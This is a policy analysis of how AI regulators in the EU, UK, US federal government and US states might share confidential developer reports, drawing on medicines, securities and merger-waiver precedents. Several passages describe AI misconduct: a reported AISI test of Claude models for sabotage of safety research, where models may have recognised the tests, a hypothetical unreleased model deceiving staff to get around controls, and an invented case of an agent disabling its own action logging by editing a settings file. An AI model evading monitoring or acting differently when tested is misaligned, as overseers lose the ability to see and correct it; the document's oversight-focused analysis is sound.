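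Clauday, a site that summarises AI news, reports in *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* that AISI tested four Claude models in scenarios designed to reveal sabotage. One was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not yet released. The researchers warned that the models may have recognised the tests, which could make sabotage look rarer than it is. Tests of unreleased models are directly relevant to internal use, but AISI could test Mythos Preview only because Anthropic chose to provide it.

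The October reversal does not clearly help with models that companies do not intend to release. The reports describe developers sharing models with AISI before release, but these models will never reach that stage. No British law requires developers to send AISI an internal-use summary instead.

CAISI has tested some unreleased models, so it may be AISI's best source on them. But AISI may not know they exist, and so may not know what to ask for. With the developers' consent, the institutes could exchange lists of the unreleased models they have tested. Even a list would need careful handling, because it would reveal models that companies had not announced.

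## Writing a confidentiality agreement across borders

The US-UK memorandum of 2024 does not specify who may read a shared report or who may receive it next. The EU's AI Office needs firmer terms because Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets it exchange confidential information with a regulator outside the EU only under a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

Medicines and securities regulators have used cross-border confidentiality arrangements for more than twenty years, and an AI agreement could borrow most of its clauses from theirs. It is less clear who can sign one. New York's DFS office probably counts as a regulator, but AISI and CAISI may not, even though they have far more experience testing models.

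### What Article 78(5) requires

Article 78(5) applies to the Commission, which includes the AI Office, and to the member states. They "may" exchange information, so they can still turn down a foreign authority that meets all four conditions:

1. The exchange must be necessary. The paragraph does not say for what, but the obvious answer is the work of applying the Act. The AI Office might need a foreign tester's opinion on a developer's claim that its model cannot plan a cyberattack. A foreign authority's general wish to follow AI progress would not be enough.
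2. The exchange must respect relevant international and trade agreements. World Trade Organization rules, for example, require governments to protect trade secrets, so it would be risky to send a Model Report to an office with weak security.
3. The recipient must be a regulatory authority of a country outside the EU.
4. A bilateral or multilateral arrangement must already exist and guarantee an adequate level of confidentiality. Article 78 does not define "adequate" or set a procedure for judging it, so the AI Office has to assess the recipient's laws and security itself.

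The developer's consent is not among the conditions.

An arrangement signed by another part of the Commission may not cover the AI Office. The US Food and Drug Administration has separate confidentiality commitments from the Commission's health and industry departments. The AI Office should expect to need its own arrangement.

Article 78 does not require the Commission to publish these arrangements, so an official who wants to know whether one covers a particular AI authority should ask the AI Office. The official should also ask for the text, because an arrangement might cover incident reports but not Model Reports.

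### Who counts as a "regulatory authority"?

The Act does not define "regulatory authority". On a strict reading, the term covers only bodies with legal power over companies. On a looser reading, it also covers public bodies that do the same kind of work as the AI Office, such as evaluating models.

| Body | Role | Regulatory authority? |
|---|---|---|
| DFS office | Administers New York's compulsory reporting and can consider adding requirements | Probably |
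| Cal OES | Receives compulsory reports, but the Attorney General enforces the law | Arguable |
| CAISI | Tests models by agreement, within a standards agency | Doubtful |
| AISI | Tests models by agreement, with no statutory powers | Doubtful |

The wording favours the strict reading. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has a very similar clause, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, but it permits exchanges with "relevant authorities", a broader term that EU legislators could have used in the AI Act. The best argument for the looser reading is that the fourth condition already protects companies' secrets, so excluding a secure and competent institute because it cannot compel companies to cooperate would not make those secrets safer.

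Practice elsewhere suggests that a US state's office, such as Cal OES or the DFS office, can be an authority "of" a foreign country. Under the FDA's staff guide *Confidentiality Commitments; Responding to Unauthorized Disclosure of Non-Public Information* (2023), a state or province with suitable responsibilities may count as a foreign government agency. The Ontario Securities Commission, a provincial regulator, signed an international agreement itself, according to its *Notice of IOSCO Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding*.

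AISI is unlikely to gain statutory powers soon. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the UK government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. In the US, the regulator proposed in the three major bills before Congress would qualify easily. Until then, the AI Office would be safer getting a developer's waiver before sending a confidential report to either institute.

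The problem is smaller for documents sent to Brussels. New York's law determines whether the DFS office may send a summary, and Article 78(1) protects the summary once the AI Office has it.

### The medicines commitments

The FDA and its European counterparts often need to know about the same medicine factories. The agencies' inspection reports can describe how a company makes its products, so they contain trade secrets, much as a report on internal use does.

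For years the FDA could share only part of this information. A federal regulation, available on FindLaw, lets it send confidential commercial information to foreign officials who "perform counterpart functions". The foreign agency must state in writing that it has the authority to protect the information, and promise not to disclose it without permission. The FDA normally also needs the company's consent or a finding that sharing would serve public health. But the regulation does not let the FDA send foreign officials secrets about manufacturing methods without the company's express written permission.

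In February 2012 an FDA official asked Congress for a power to share information about manufacturing processes, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *Trade secret changes critical to regulatory sharing, FDA says* (2012). Congress granted it that July. Section 379 of the US Code's *Title 21* now allows the FDA to give trade secrets to a foreign government on strict terms:

- The FDA's Commissioner must personally certify that the government has the authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets.
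- The government must promise in writing not to disclose them unless the company agrees or the US declares a relevant public health emergency.
- Information about a factory inspection can go only to a government that has the authority to obtain it in another way, and that will use it only for civil regulation.
- Other trade secrets can go only to support an investigation or alert the government that it may need one, and only if a drug has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

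The two sides also had to decide whether to trust each other's inspections. European and American teams had been assessing each other's supervisory systems since May 2014, according to a European Medicines Agency press release reproduced by Sandle (2017). In March 2017 the two sides agreed to recognise each other's factory inspections.

EU regulators still needed to be able to read the FDA's full inspection reports. On 23 August 2017, the European Medicines Agency's *Strengthening EU-US cooperation in medicine inspections* (2017) announced a new commitment that allowed the FDA to share these reports with them, including trade secrets. PharmTech notes that the two sides had signed confidentiality agreements since 2003, but those did not allow a complete exchange. With the full reports, each regulator could base decisions on the other's findings and send its own inspectors to riskier factories.

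National inspectors in the EU had to wait longer for unredacted reports because the FDA first had to sign a similar commitment with each country (Brennan, 2017, *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*).

The confidentiality commitments are short and do not create legal obligations. The FDA's *Confidentiality Commitments* page explains that a commitment must be in place before the FDA shares non-public information, but that the commitment never requires either side to share anything. The main use of a commitment is to meet the conditions for sharing in the sender's law.

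Neither side could promise complete secrecy. In the text the FDA published, the EU bodies promise to protect American information as far as the exceptions in the EU's law on public access to documents allow. The AI Office is subject to the same law and would have to make the same reservation. On the American side, section 379 exempts certain foreign information about drugs from freedom of information requests, but only for 36 months unless the agreement sets a different date. CAISI could not use this exemption for AI reports, so it would have to rely on more general ones.

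### The securities memorandum

Agreements between pairs of authorities take a long time to negotiate, and a securities fraud can involve banks and brokers in many countries. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of market regulators, therefore created a single agreement that any qualified member can sign. IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002) is not legally binding either, but its admission process is demanding.

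An applicant fills in a questionnaire about its legal powers and attaches the laws that grant them. It must show that it, or another public body in its jurisdiction, can obtain bank and brokerage records and compel people to give statements. It must also be able to pass this evidence to foreign authorities, even when it has no interest of its own in the case. Teams that include experienced regulators check the answers, and a committee of IOSCO chairs decides. An authority that lacks a power can commit to seeking it and apply again after its law changes.

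IOSCO also pressured members that stayed out. CMS's *IOSCO* (2013) describes a resolution to gradually restrict their influence over the organisation's key decisions.

Once admitted, an authority may use what it receives for the purpose stated in its request and for related enforcement, including criminal prosecutions. It needs the sender's consent for anything else. The sender may refuse a request on four grounds:

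- Helping would break its own law.
- It has already started a criminal case against the same people on the same facts, or they have already received a final punishment there on the same charges.
- The request does not follow the memorandum.
- Refusal is in the public interest or the essential national interest.

An authority that refuses a request must give reasons and consult the other authority. It cannot refuse on the grounds that the conduct under investigation would be legal in its own country. That rule would be useful for AI, since a theft of model weights can be a reportable incident in the EU but not in California.

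The memorandum had eight signatories in its first year, according to IOSCO (2022). By the end of 2024, 130 of the 157 eligible members had signed. IOSCO counted 6,359 information exchanges in 2024, up from 526 in 2006. The 2024 figure includes exchanges under a newer version of the agreement that requires stronger enforcement powers. Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) names Belize as the latest signatory.

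### An outline for AI reports

The AI Office and the DFS office would be a good first pair, because the law gives each a role and New York's sharing clause is broad. They could start from the EU Official Journal's *Template document for cooperation arrangements concerning the exchange of information* (2025), written for supervisors of crypto markets. It begins with each authority describing its legal basis for exchanging information. An AI agreement should begin the same way, so that each side knows what the other can lawfully send. It could then use the following clauses.

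| Clause | Suggested term | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Name the offices and the types of document, and include models that the developer may never release | FDA commitments |
| Purpose | Allow use for assessing and reducing serious risks from frontier models; require the sender's consent for any other use | IOSCO memorandum, with narrower uses |
| Developer notice | Tell the developer before the transfer, unless this would harm an investigation or delay an urgent warning | None |
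| Onward sharing | Require the sender's written consent, and advance notice if the law compels the recipient to share | FDA commitments and IOSCO memorandum |
| Security | List the permitted readers, encrypt transfers, log access and delete files when the purpose ends | EU AI Act for deletion |
| Refusal | List the grounds, and give written reasons within 30 days | IOSCO memorandum, which has no deadline |
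| Breach | Report a leak within one day of discovering it, then contain it and tell the developer | FDA staff guide |

The scope clause should name the AI Office rather than the whole Commission. The FDA treats it as an unauthorised disclosure if a foreign agency's staff pass information to colleagues the commitment does not cover. The clause should also exclude classified information, which needs a separate agreement between governments.

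The purpose clause will be the hardest to negotiate because the AI Office can penalise developers, which gives them a reason to write less candid summaries for New York. The clause should stop the AI Office from using a summary as evidence against the developer without New York's consent. It should still let the AI Office use its own powers to demand information from the developer after reading the summary, so that officials who learn of a danger can ask about it.

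Neither the FDA nor the IOSCO precedent gives a company a general right to know about a transfer. The FDA can share some commercial information without the company's consent, and IOSCO members keep their requests confidential. Secrecy makes sense when the company is a suspect, but most exchanges of AI reports would involve no suspected offence. A developer that knows about a transfer can point out trade secrets or an outdated passage. It would have a right to comment but no veto, though a testing contract might separately require its consent.

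The two offices would have to deal with a conflict with EU law over onward sharing, because a non-binding agreement with New York cannot remove the AI Office's duty to answer a national authority's request under Article 75(3). The AI Office should explain this before it receives anything. It could also promise to tell the DFS office about such a request before answering it, much as IOSCO members warn each other before they comply with a legally enforceable demand.

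The national authority could then agree to protect the document on the same terms. The UK medicines regulator set a precedent in a commitment published by the FDA (2017), promising to protect FDA information that reached it through EU bodies as carefully as information that came directly from the FDA. Spain's commitment is stricter. If the Spanish medicines agency needs to tell regional authorities about FDA information, it describes the information in general terms, removes anything non-public and gets the FDA to agree first.

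Some material, such as an exact description of how a developer monitors its internal models, may be too sensitive to send. The security clause could let a visiting official read it at the sender's office instead. The FDA regulation allows visiting foreign scientists to see trade secrets during a joint review or training while the FDA keeps physical control of the information.

The two offices should add a developer's contract and secrecy classification to IOSCO's grounds for refusing a request. They should be wary of copying the "essential national interest" ground without limiting it, because a government could use it to block every request about an important model. Requiring written reasons for refusals would at least show how often this happens.

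The breach clause should let the sender suspend sharing while it investigates, and end the agreement if the recipient cannot protect the sender's documents. Under the IOSCO memorandum, information stays confidential even after an authority leaves the arrangement. An AI agreement needs the same rule, because a description of a developer's security could help an attacker for years.

### Where the comparison breaks down

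Medicines and securities regulators had legal powers long before they wrote these agreements. AISI and CAISI would fail an AI version of IOSCO's admission test, because neither can compel a developer to produce records. A lower standard would admit them, but they could then share only what developers had chosen to give them. A drug company, by contrast, must accept inspection even if it dislikes how regulators share reports.

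The FDA's rule on inspection reports would also work badly for internal use because it requires the recipient to have the authority to obtain the information in some other way. AISI has no such authority, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office has it for models that never reach the market. If Congress copied this condition into an AI law, it could block the sharing of reports on the models that foreign authorities have the fewest other ways to learn about.

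IOSCO's memorandum is also written for investigations. A request must describe the facts behind it and identify the laws that someone may have broken. An authority that wants to compare two accounts of an unreleased model may not suspect anyone of breaking a law, so an AI agreement needs to allow routine exchanges as well.

Drug inspectors had years to compare their methods before they relied on each other's findings, but AI testers are at an earlier stage. When the US and UK institutes tested the same models in 2024, some of their results supported different conclusions. An AI agreement should therefore require the sender to describe its test methods along with the results, but should not require the recipient to accept the sender's conclusions.

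### Would the Manchester Compact cover these exchanges?

The UK will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), lists four aims. Humans should be able to notice when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The fourth aim is that AI should benefit the public.

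None of these aims covers the exchange of confidential reports between authorities. If a developer reported an incident to one government, the Compact as announced would not require or permit that government to tell another. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has also offered other countries AISI's expertise, which could help them test models but does not guarantee them access to AISI's files.

The final text could still address sharing, and Article 78(5) allows multilateral arrangements. But the G20 includes China and Russia, and the US is unlikely to support an agreement that sends American developers' secrets to either. Under a more realistic Compact, each government would commit to giving one authority the legal power to receive and protect foreign reports, and the authorities would choose their own partners.

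Even that may meet resistance, because governments have agreed to limit new AI regulation. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* reports that in September 2026 the G20 supported an American effort to avoid creating new AI regulators. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that all members, including China and Russia, backed the accord. Governments could avoid a dispute over new regulators by giving the power to an existing body, as New York did. AISI plans to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and could include a model confidentiality arrangement among them.

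## Passing on the finding when the report cannot be shared

A confidentiality agreement does not help an official whose own law or contract forbids the transfer. Cal OES, for example, may have no power to send CAISI an internal-use summary, however well CAISI would protect it. The official can still ask the developer to sign a waiver or to send the report to the other authority itself. If the developer will do neither, the official can write a warning that describes the danger and leaves out the protected detail.

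| Substitute | Speed | What arrives | Dependence on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Immediate if the developer signed it in advance, otherwise days or weeks | The full report and, if the waiver covers it, the authority's own analysis | Total |
| Filing with several authorities | As fast as the developer chooses or the law requires | The full report, without the first authority's analysis | Total, unless a law requires the second filing |
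| Warning | Hours | The hazard and how to reduce it | Small |

In an emergency, the official should send the warning first and ask for the full report to follow. If a statute bars the authority from sharing the report, it is better to ask the developer to file it directly with the other agency than to ask for a waiver. The developer's consent may not give the authority the legal power to share the report, but the developer can usually send its own document to anyone.

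### How merger waivers work

When two multinational companies want to merge, competition authorities in several countries may review the deal. Each collects internal documents, data and testimony, and confidentiality laws generally stop the authorities from discussing this material with each other.

In 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice published the *Model Waiver of Confidentiality*, a standard letter for companies to sign. It lets the US agency disclose a company's information to the foreign authorities named in the letter, for one investigation only. The waiver covers documents, conversations and any of the agency's own analysis that reflects the company's information. The information remains protected from disclosure to anyone else. The company usually gives each foreign authority a separate waiver at the same time, so that those authorities can also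 share its information with the US agency.

Each authority applies its own law to protect what it receives. The US agencies treat material from abroad as if they had requested it directly from the company, and they will notify the company if someone sues for it under the Freedom of Information Act.

Antitrust officials working under a confidentiality waiver mostly talk, and only sometimes show each other documents, according to the Department of Justice and FTC's *Model Waiver of Confidentiality Frequently Asked Questions* (2015). An AI official could likewise ask a developer for permission just to talk. A developer that would never let Cal OES hand over a summary might let it discuss one page of that summary for an hour.

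Companies agree to waivers because they want the deal to go through. They usually cannot complete a merger until the authorities have finished their reviews, and the FTC advises that waivers often speed up the process. A waiver also saves the company from answering the same questions repeatedly and makes it less likely that two authorities will demand incompatible changes to the deal. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2018) also lists more effective remedies as a benefit. Signing is voluntary. The US agencies promise that refusing will not prejudice the outcome but say it may affect the timing, and companies often sign for that reason alone.

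### Would an AI developer sign one?

An AI developer has much less to gain from a waiver. Nobody has to approve a model that stays inside the company, so there is no approval to speed up. The waiver also gives the company's secrets to a second group of officials, who may have the power to penalise it.

Lawsuits are another worry. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Thierer warned that a proposed system for reporting AI incidents could lead to them. Jeanmarie, of the Future Society, argued that a well-designed system reduces that risk, because a company that learned from incidents and made improvements has evidence that it acted reasonably. This argument supports keeping careful records and fixing problems more than it supports signing a waiver, since the company has that evidence whether or not a second authority has read it.

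A developer has a stronger incentive to grant a waiver when it wants something from a government. During the June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models, a waiver that helped officials resolve their concerns sooner would have greatly benefited the company. The MONITOR Act would create a similar incentive for every advanced model, because developers would need approval before release. Neither incentive helps with models that companies never plan to release.

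An official can make a waiver more attractive by asking for less. The International Competition Network, an association of competition authorities, has its own template, *Appendix C. ICN Model Waiver Form*, which companies can limit to part of a case, such as the remedies. An AI waiver could cover only the passage on monitoring failures. It should specify:

- which documents it covers, including later updates, since internal-use summaries normally arrive every three months;
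- whether it covers the authority's own notes and test results;
- who may receive the information, and whether they may pass it on;
- whether the recipient may use it to penalise the developer.

The best time to ask the developer for a waiver is when it files the report. The US competition agencies find waivers most valuable early in an investigation, and a developer is likely to be less worried about signing before anything has gone wrong.

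Competition authorities can cooperate to some extent without a waiver. The International Competition Network's *Merger Cooperation and Information Exchange* (2019) lists topics they may be able to discuss, including public information, the timing of a review and an agency's own views. Similarly, Cal OES might suggest that CAISI ask a developer how it monitors long coding tasks. Such a suggestion would be most useful to an authority that can demand an answer, such as the AI Office when it supervises the model. The official making the suggestion has to keep the question fairly general, because a very precise one would reveal what is in the report.

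### What developers have promised to tell governments

Some developers have promised in their published safety frameworks to inform governments without being asked. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria, including one on sharing information with governments and other companies.

| Company | Score | What the company promised |
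|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | To give the government of the United Arab Emirates more detailed information, and to share threat intelligence with industry |
| Anthropic (earlier policy) | 90% | To tell a US government entity when a model needs stronger protection than the company's "ASL-2" safeguards, and to share worrying weapons-related abilities with bodies such as AI safety institutes |
| Amazon | 75% | To share information about threats with government agencies and other developers |
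| Google DeepMind | 50% | To "aim to" share listed types of information with "appropriate government authorities" |
| OpenAI | 10% | To work with government and industry, without specifying what it would share |

Seven of the twelve companies scored 25% or less. The scores measure how firm and specific the written promises are. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents. OpenAI, for example, scored 10% but has given the US and UK institutes access to models for testing.

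Google DeepMind's promise applies only if the company judges that a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", according to the November 2025 wording quoted by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a research and advocacy group. If the company believes its safeguards work, it has nothing to report under this promise, even though a government might want to check whether they do.

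These promises can also change. While Stelling and colleagues were writing, Anthropic published version 3 of its policy, which removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Anthropic's 90% score is for the earlier policy, so an official should check that a promise is still in the current text before relying on it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, reports that Google DeepMind has extended its framework to cover internal deployment. It recommends that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold, which suggests that OpenAI had not made a satisfactory commitment by then. The Index gives OpenAI a B- for information sharing, but that grade combines ten indicators, including whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, so it does not specifically measure how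 well OpenAI keeps governments informed.

State law gives the firmer promises some force. California's maximum penalty of $1 million also applies when a large developer breaks its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. In New York, the maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to IRMI. If a company's framework says it will notify the UK's AISI of a dangerous ability, a US state could therefore penalise it for failing to do so. It would be much harder to prove that a company had failed to "aim to" notify AISI, which gives company lawyers a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

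### Filing the same report with several authorities

An official can ask the developer to send a report to the other authority instead of asking for permission to forward it. The developer does not need a legal gateway to share its own document, though secrecy classification, export controls or a contract could still stop it. The recipient's own rules then apply to each copy. In New York, for instance, the DFS office has broad power to send its copy onward.

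This works best if the developer files identical documents with both authorities. The authorities could check that the documents match without showing each other the text by comparing a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing even one word produces a different code. If the codes differ, both authorities can ask the developer why.

However, the second authority does not learn of the first authority's doubts about the report. If Cal OES staff have spent a month finding weaknesses in a summary, CAISI will have to find them again.

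A law can also require developers to send a second copy of a report. If developers report incidents under an approved federal standard instead of the state rules, New York, unlike California, requires them to send the state a copy at the same time. This is a big difference because California may not receive those reports, although *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a comparison by the law firm Cooley, describes New York's mechanism as mirroring California's.

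Suppose that both states approve the same federal standard in 2027, and a developer declares that it will follow it. In August, one of its unreleased models deceives staff to get around the company's controls, in a way that clearly qualifies as a critical safety incident. The developer reports this to a federal agency and sends New York a copy. It sends California nothing, and the consequences for the state go beyond one missing document:

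- Cal OES has no report to review or to send to anyone else.
- The incident may be missing from California's annual report to legislators, which covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed.
- If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also breaks California's law. But California will struggle to notice that a federal report is late or incomplete if it never receives any.

California would still have other sources. The developer would have to keep filing internal-use summaries, members of the public could report the incident, and the DFS office could choose to send its copy. Any of these might arrive weeks later or not at all.

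Cal OES can avoid the problem without waiting for the Legislature. Under the text on CounselStack, it "may" approve a federal standard but does not have to, so it could delay approval until the federal agency agrees to forward the reports. Writing its own copying requirement into the approval would be riskier, because a developer could object that the Legislature had expressly decided not to insist on reports to the state.

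New York's rule has gaps too. It covers only the reports that the federal standard requires, so a near miss that a developer reported voluntarily might never reach the DFS office. If the federal government classified the reporting process, a developer might also be unable to send a copy of its report to a state office whose staff lack clearances.

### Writing a warning without the secrets

An official who cannot get the developer's help, or cannot wait for it, can still warn people about the hazard. Here is an invented passage from a developer's internal-use summary:

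> In 14 of 2,300 long coding tasks between 3 and 21 May, Heron, an unreleased model that writes about 60% of our training code, switched off the program that records its actions. Nobody had told it to. It did this by editing a settings file that the program reloads every ten minutes. We noticed because our storage bill fell. We have locked the file and consider the remaining risk low.

A warning based on it might read:

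> A developer has found that an AI agent working on long coding tasks sometimes switched off the software that recorded its actions, although nobody had told it to. Anyone running such agents should make sure the agents cannot change their own monitoring, and should check the records against a separate measure of activity. We have read the developer's account but have not tested the model.

The warning leaves out the model's name and its share of the coding, which would show competitors how far the company has automated its research. It also leaves out the settings file and the ten-minute interval, which could help an attacker. The number of tasks is also sensitive because it shows how heavily the company uses the model.

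The recipient can act on the warning immediately, but it cannot tell whether the agent did this in 0.6% of tasks or 60%, whether locking the file solved the problem, or whether the company was right to call the risk low. It also does not know which developer to ask. If another authority sends a warning about the same incident, the recipient may count it twice.

The sender can reduce these losses with little effort. Changing "sometimes" to "in fewer than 1 in 100 tasks" would preserve the most useful number without revealing how many tasks the model performed. A reference number that every authority uses for the same incident would prevent double counting. The last sentence of the warning is also important, because without it a reader might assume that the authority had confirmed the finding.

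Removing the company's name does not guarantee anonymity. Only a few companies build frontier models, and a competitor that knows the date and type of work may guess which company it was. A good test of what to remove is California's rule for its annual report, which requires Cal OES to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security.

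A warning also has to be lawful, and a close paraphrase of a summary may count as sharing it. The safest warning describes only a general hazard and gives practical advice. If there is time, the official could show the developer the draft and allow a day for objections, which is much quicker than negotiating a waiver. If the finding is classified, the agency that classified it would need to approve an unclassified version.

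### The alerts promised in Paris

Several governments and companies have promised to share more alerts. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. In a post quoted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said that everyone had made commitments, including to share alerts better after serious incidents.

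The text is more cautious. In the version Government.nl published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories commit to information sharing and early warning systems in general terms. They "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They do not specify who should send an alert, how quickly, or what it should contain. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, and on alerts that criticism seems fair.

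It could still be useful for internal models. The signatories list "precursor signals of serious harm" among the things worth sharing and expressly mention exchanges between governments. An agent that switches off its monitoring without hurting anyone would fit that description, although it might not count as an incident under the state laws. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. A foreign authority could read those findings without a waiver or a legal gateway.

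The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies that signed on the day, and leaves the list open. The Dutch government's list, published the next day, adds the UK, Japan and Sierra Leone. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the US, Google and Meta did not sign. The European Union is not on either list, although France, Finland and the Netherlands are. AISI is therefore the only main recipient of confidential AI reports whose government has signed. It could propose a standard form for warnings, with a shared reference number, a rounded frequency and a note on whether the sender has tested the model. CAISI and the AI Office could use the same form without joining the declaration.

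## Protecting a report after it has been passed on

A full report contains a developer's secrets, which a warning can leave out. Once a second authority has a copy, keeping those secrets safe also depends on that authority's public records law and computer security. Courts and legislators in its jurisdiction may also be able to demand the report.

### Public records requests

A journalist who cannot get an incident report from Cal OES can ask every other public body that has a copy, and each body answers under its own law.

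| Law | Main protection for a developer's report | What may be exposed |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Records Act | Specific exemption for reports filed under SB 53 | Reports first filed in another state, unless a general exemption applies |
| New York Freedom of Information Law | Specific exemption for reports filed with the DFS office | Reports first filed in another state, unless a general exemption applies |
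| US Freedom of Information Act | Exemption 4, for trade secrets and confidential business information | Federal test results, and accounts of incidents that a court does not consider "commercial" |
| UK Freedom of Information Act | Exemptions for information supplied in confidence or obtained from another state | AISI's own test results |
| EU access-to-documents regulation | Exceptions for commercial interests, investigations, public security and international relations | Any passage that no exception covers |

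Cal OES keeps its own exemption when it shares a report with another agency that promises confidentiality. Section 7921.505 of the California Government Code also requires the head of the receiving agency to authorise each reader in writing, so Cal OES should get the promise and the list of readers before it sends anything. The section refers to "a governmental agency" without limiting the term to California agencies, so CAISI should qualify, and a foreign authority might.

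This rule protects only California's copy, because CAISI's copy is a federal record. The US Act exempts information that other statutes keep secret, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws* explains that these statutes must be federal. A federal statute passed since 2009 must also cite the relevant paragraph of the Act, according to the Department of Justice. An AI bill in Congress would need that citation to protect developers' reports in this way.

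Until then, CAISI would rely mainly on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets as well as commercial or financial information that is confidential and "obtained from a person". The Department of Justice's guide to the Act says a "person" can be a state government or a foreign agency, so a report does not lose protection merely because Cal OES or AISI forwarded it.

The Supreme Court relaxed the test for confidentiality in 2019. Information now qualifies if its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is required, but the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies to consider it. CAISI should therefore put its assurance in writing before it receives a report.

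The requirement that information be "commercial" could be harder for incident reports to meet. In 1998 a court found that records of medical emergencies on airliners did not count as commercial merely because the emergencies happened on commercial flights. But an appeals court treated safety reports from the nuclear power industry as commercial because disclosure could affect the companies' fortunes. A description of how an unreleased model writes training code resembles the nuclear reports. A bare statement that a model escaped from a test is harder to classify.

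CAISI's own findings have less protection. In a 1969 case in the Department of Justice's guide, a federal agency tested manufacturers' hearing aids with its own staff and equipment. The court held that Exemption 4 did not cover the results because the agency had not obtained them from a person. CAISI's score for a developer's model seems similar, unless a reader could use it to work out something the developer had supplied. A good reason to test under a cooperative research agreement is that federal law then lets CAISI protect commercially sensitive results for up to five years.

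The EU's regulation on public access to documents covers documents that an institution receives as well as those it writes. In September 2023 a journalist asked the European Commission for the social network X's first risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. The Commission refused, relying on a general presumption that disclosure would harm X's commercial interests and an investigation. The European Ombudsman found in her *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) that this was maladministration and that the Commission should have assessed the document individually. The Commission had already rejected her recommendation, which was not binding.

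Her reasoning applies less strongly to AI. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish their risk reports, with redactions, so X could not expect complete secrecy. Developers have no duty to publish a full Model Report. The AI Office therefore has a better case for a general presumption, but would be sensible to ask developers to mark the sensitive passages when they file.

The UK exemption for information from another state also covers territories outside the UK, so AISI could use it for a report from California or New York. The exemption applies while the terms on which the report was sent require confidentiality, or while the sender could reasonably expect confidentiality. Stating the terms in a covering letter would avoid a dispute later.

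Section 1422 of New York's law requires developers to file internal-use summaries, but the clause that should exempt them from disclosure refers instead to assessments under section 1421. The legislature plainly meant to protect the summaries, and a court would probably agree, but the DFS office should also cite the state's trade secret exemption when it refuses a request for them.

### Court orders and legislative demands

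An exemption from a public records law does not normally excuse an agency from obeying a court order. Someone suing a developer could ask a judge to order Cal OES to produce the company's reports. Under § 7921.505, producing them in the lawsuit would not waive California's exemption, so Cal OES could still refuse later public records requests. An agency that receives a court demand for a report should tell the developer and the authority that sent it the report, then ask the judge to limit who may read the report and keep it out of the public court file.

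State courts generally cannot enforce a subpoena against a federal agency. A report held by CAISI may therefore be harder to obtain through a lawsuit in a California state court than one held by Cal OES, although the person suing can also demand the report from the developer.

Reports are harder to keep from legislators. The US Freedom of Information Act gives agencies no authority to withhold anything from Congress, and the Constitution protects members who publish documents as part of their legislative work.

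A confidential European document can become public in Washington. On 28 January 2026 the House Judiciary Committee published the Commission's 183-page decision to fine X €120 million, which it said it had obtained by subpoena. The Commission had not yet published the decision. Its spokesperson said it first had to check for confidential information, according to *EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk's X Released by US Lawmakers* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). The published copy had redactions, but *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) found them inconsistent. They covered most of the figures on researchers' applications for data but not the May 2024 acceptance rate of 4.7%.

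AI developers face similar demands. The committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, subpoenaed OpenAI in November 2025 about its dealings with foreign governments, as Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reported. In March 2026 he wrote to ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026), the subpoenas still apply and cover communications with the Commission and EU member states.

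Jordan's concern is online speech, and no public evidence shows that the committee has obtained a Model Report. But a Model Report is a communication with the Commission, so the demand could cover one. The AI Office cannot stop the committee from obtaining a report by improving its own security, because the developer also has a copy. It can, however, leave out of its letters to a developer other companies' secrets and anything it has learned from a foreign authority.

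### A safety report in an enforcement case

An authority that receives a report to help it understand a danger may later want to use it against the developer. The Commission received X's risk assessment in September 2023 and opened a formal investigation into X that December, partly because of what the assessment contained. This use was legitimate because X had filed the assessment under the law that the Commission was enforcing. It would be more contentious for a consumer protection agency to open an investigation based on an internal-use summary that it had received from New York.

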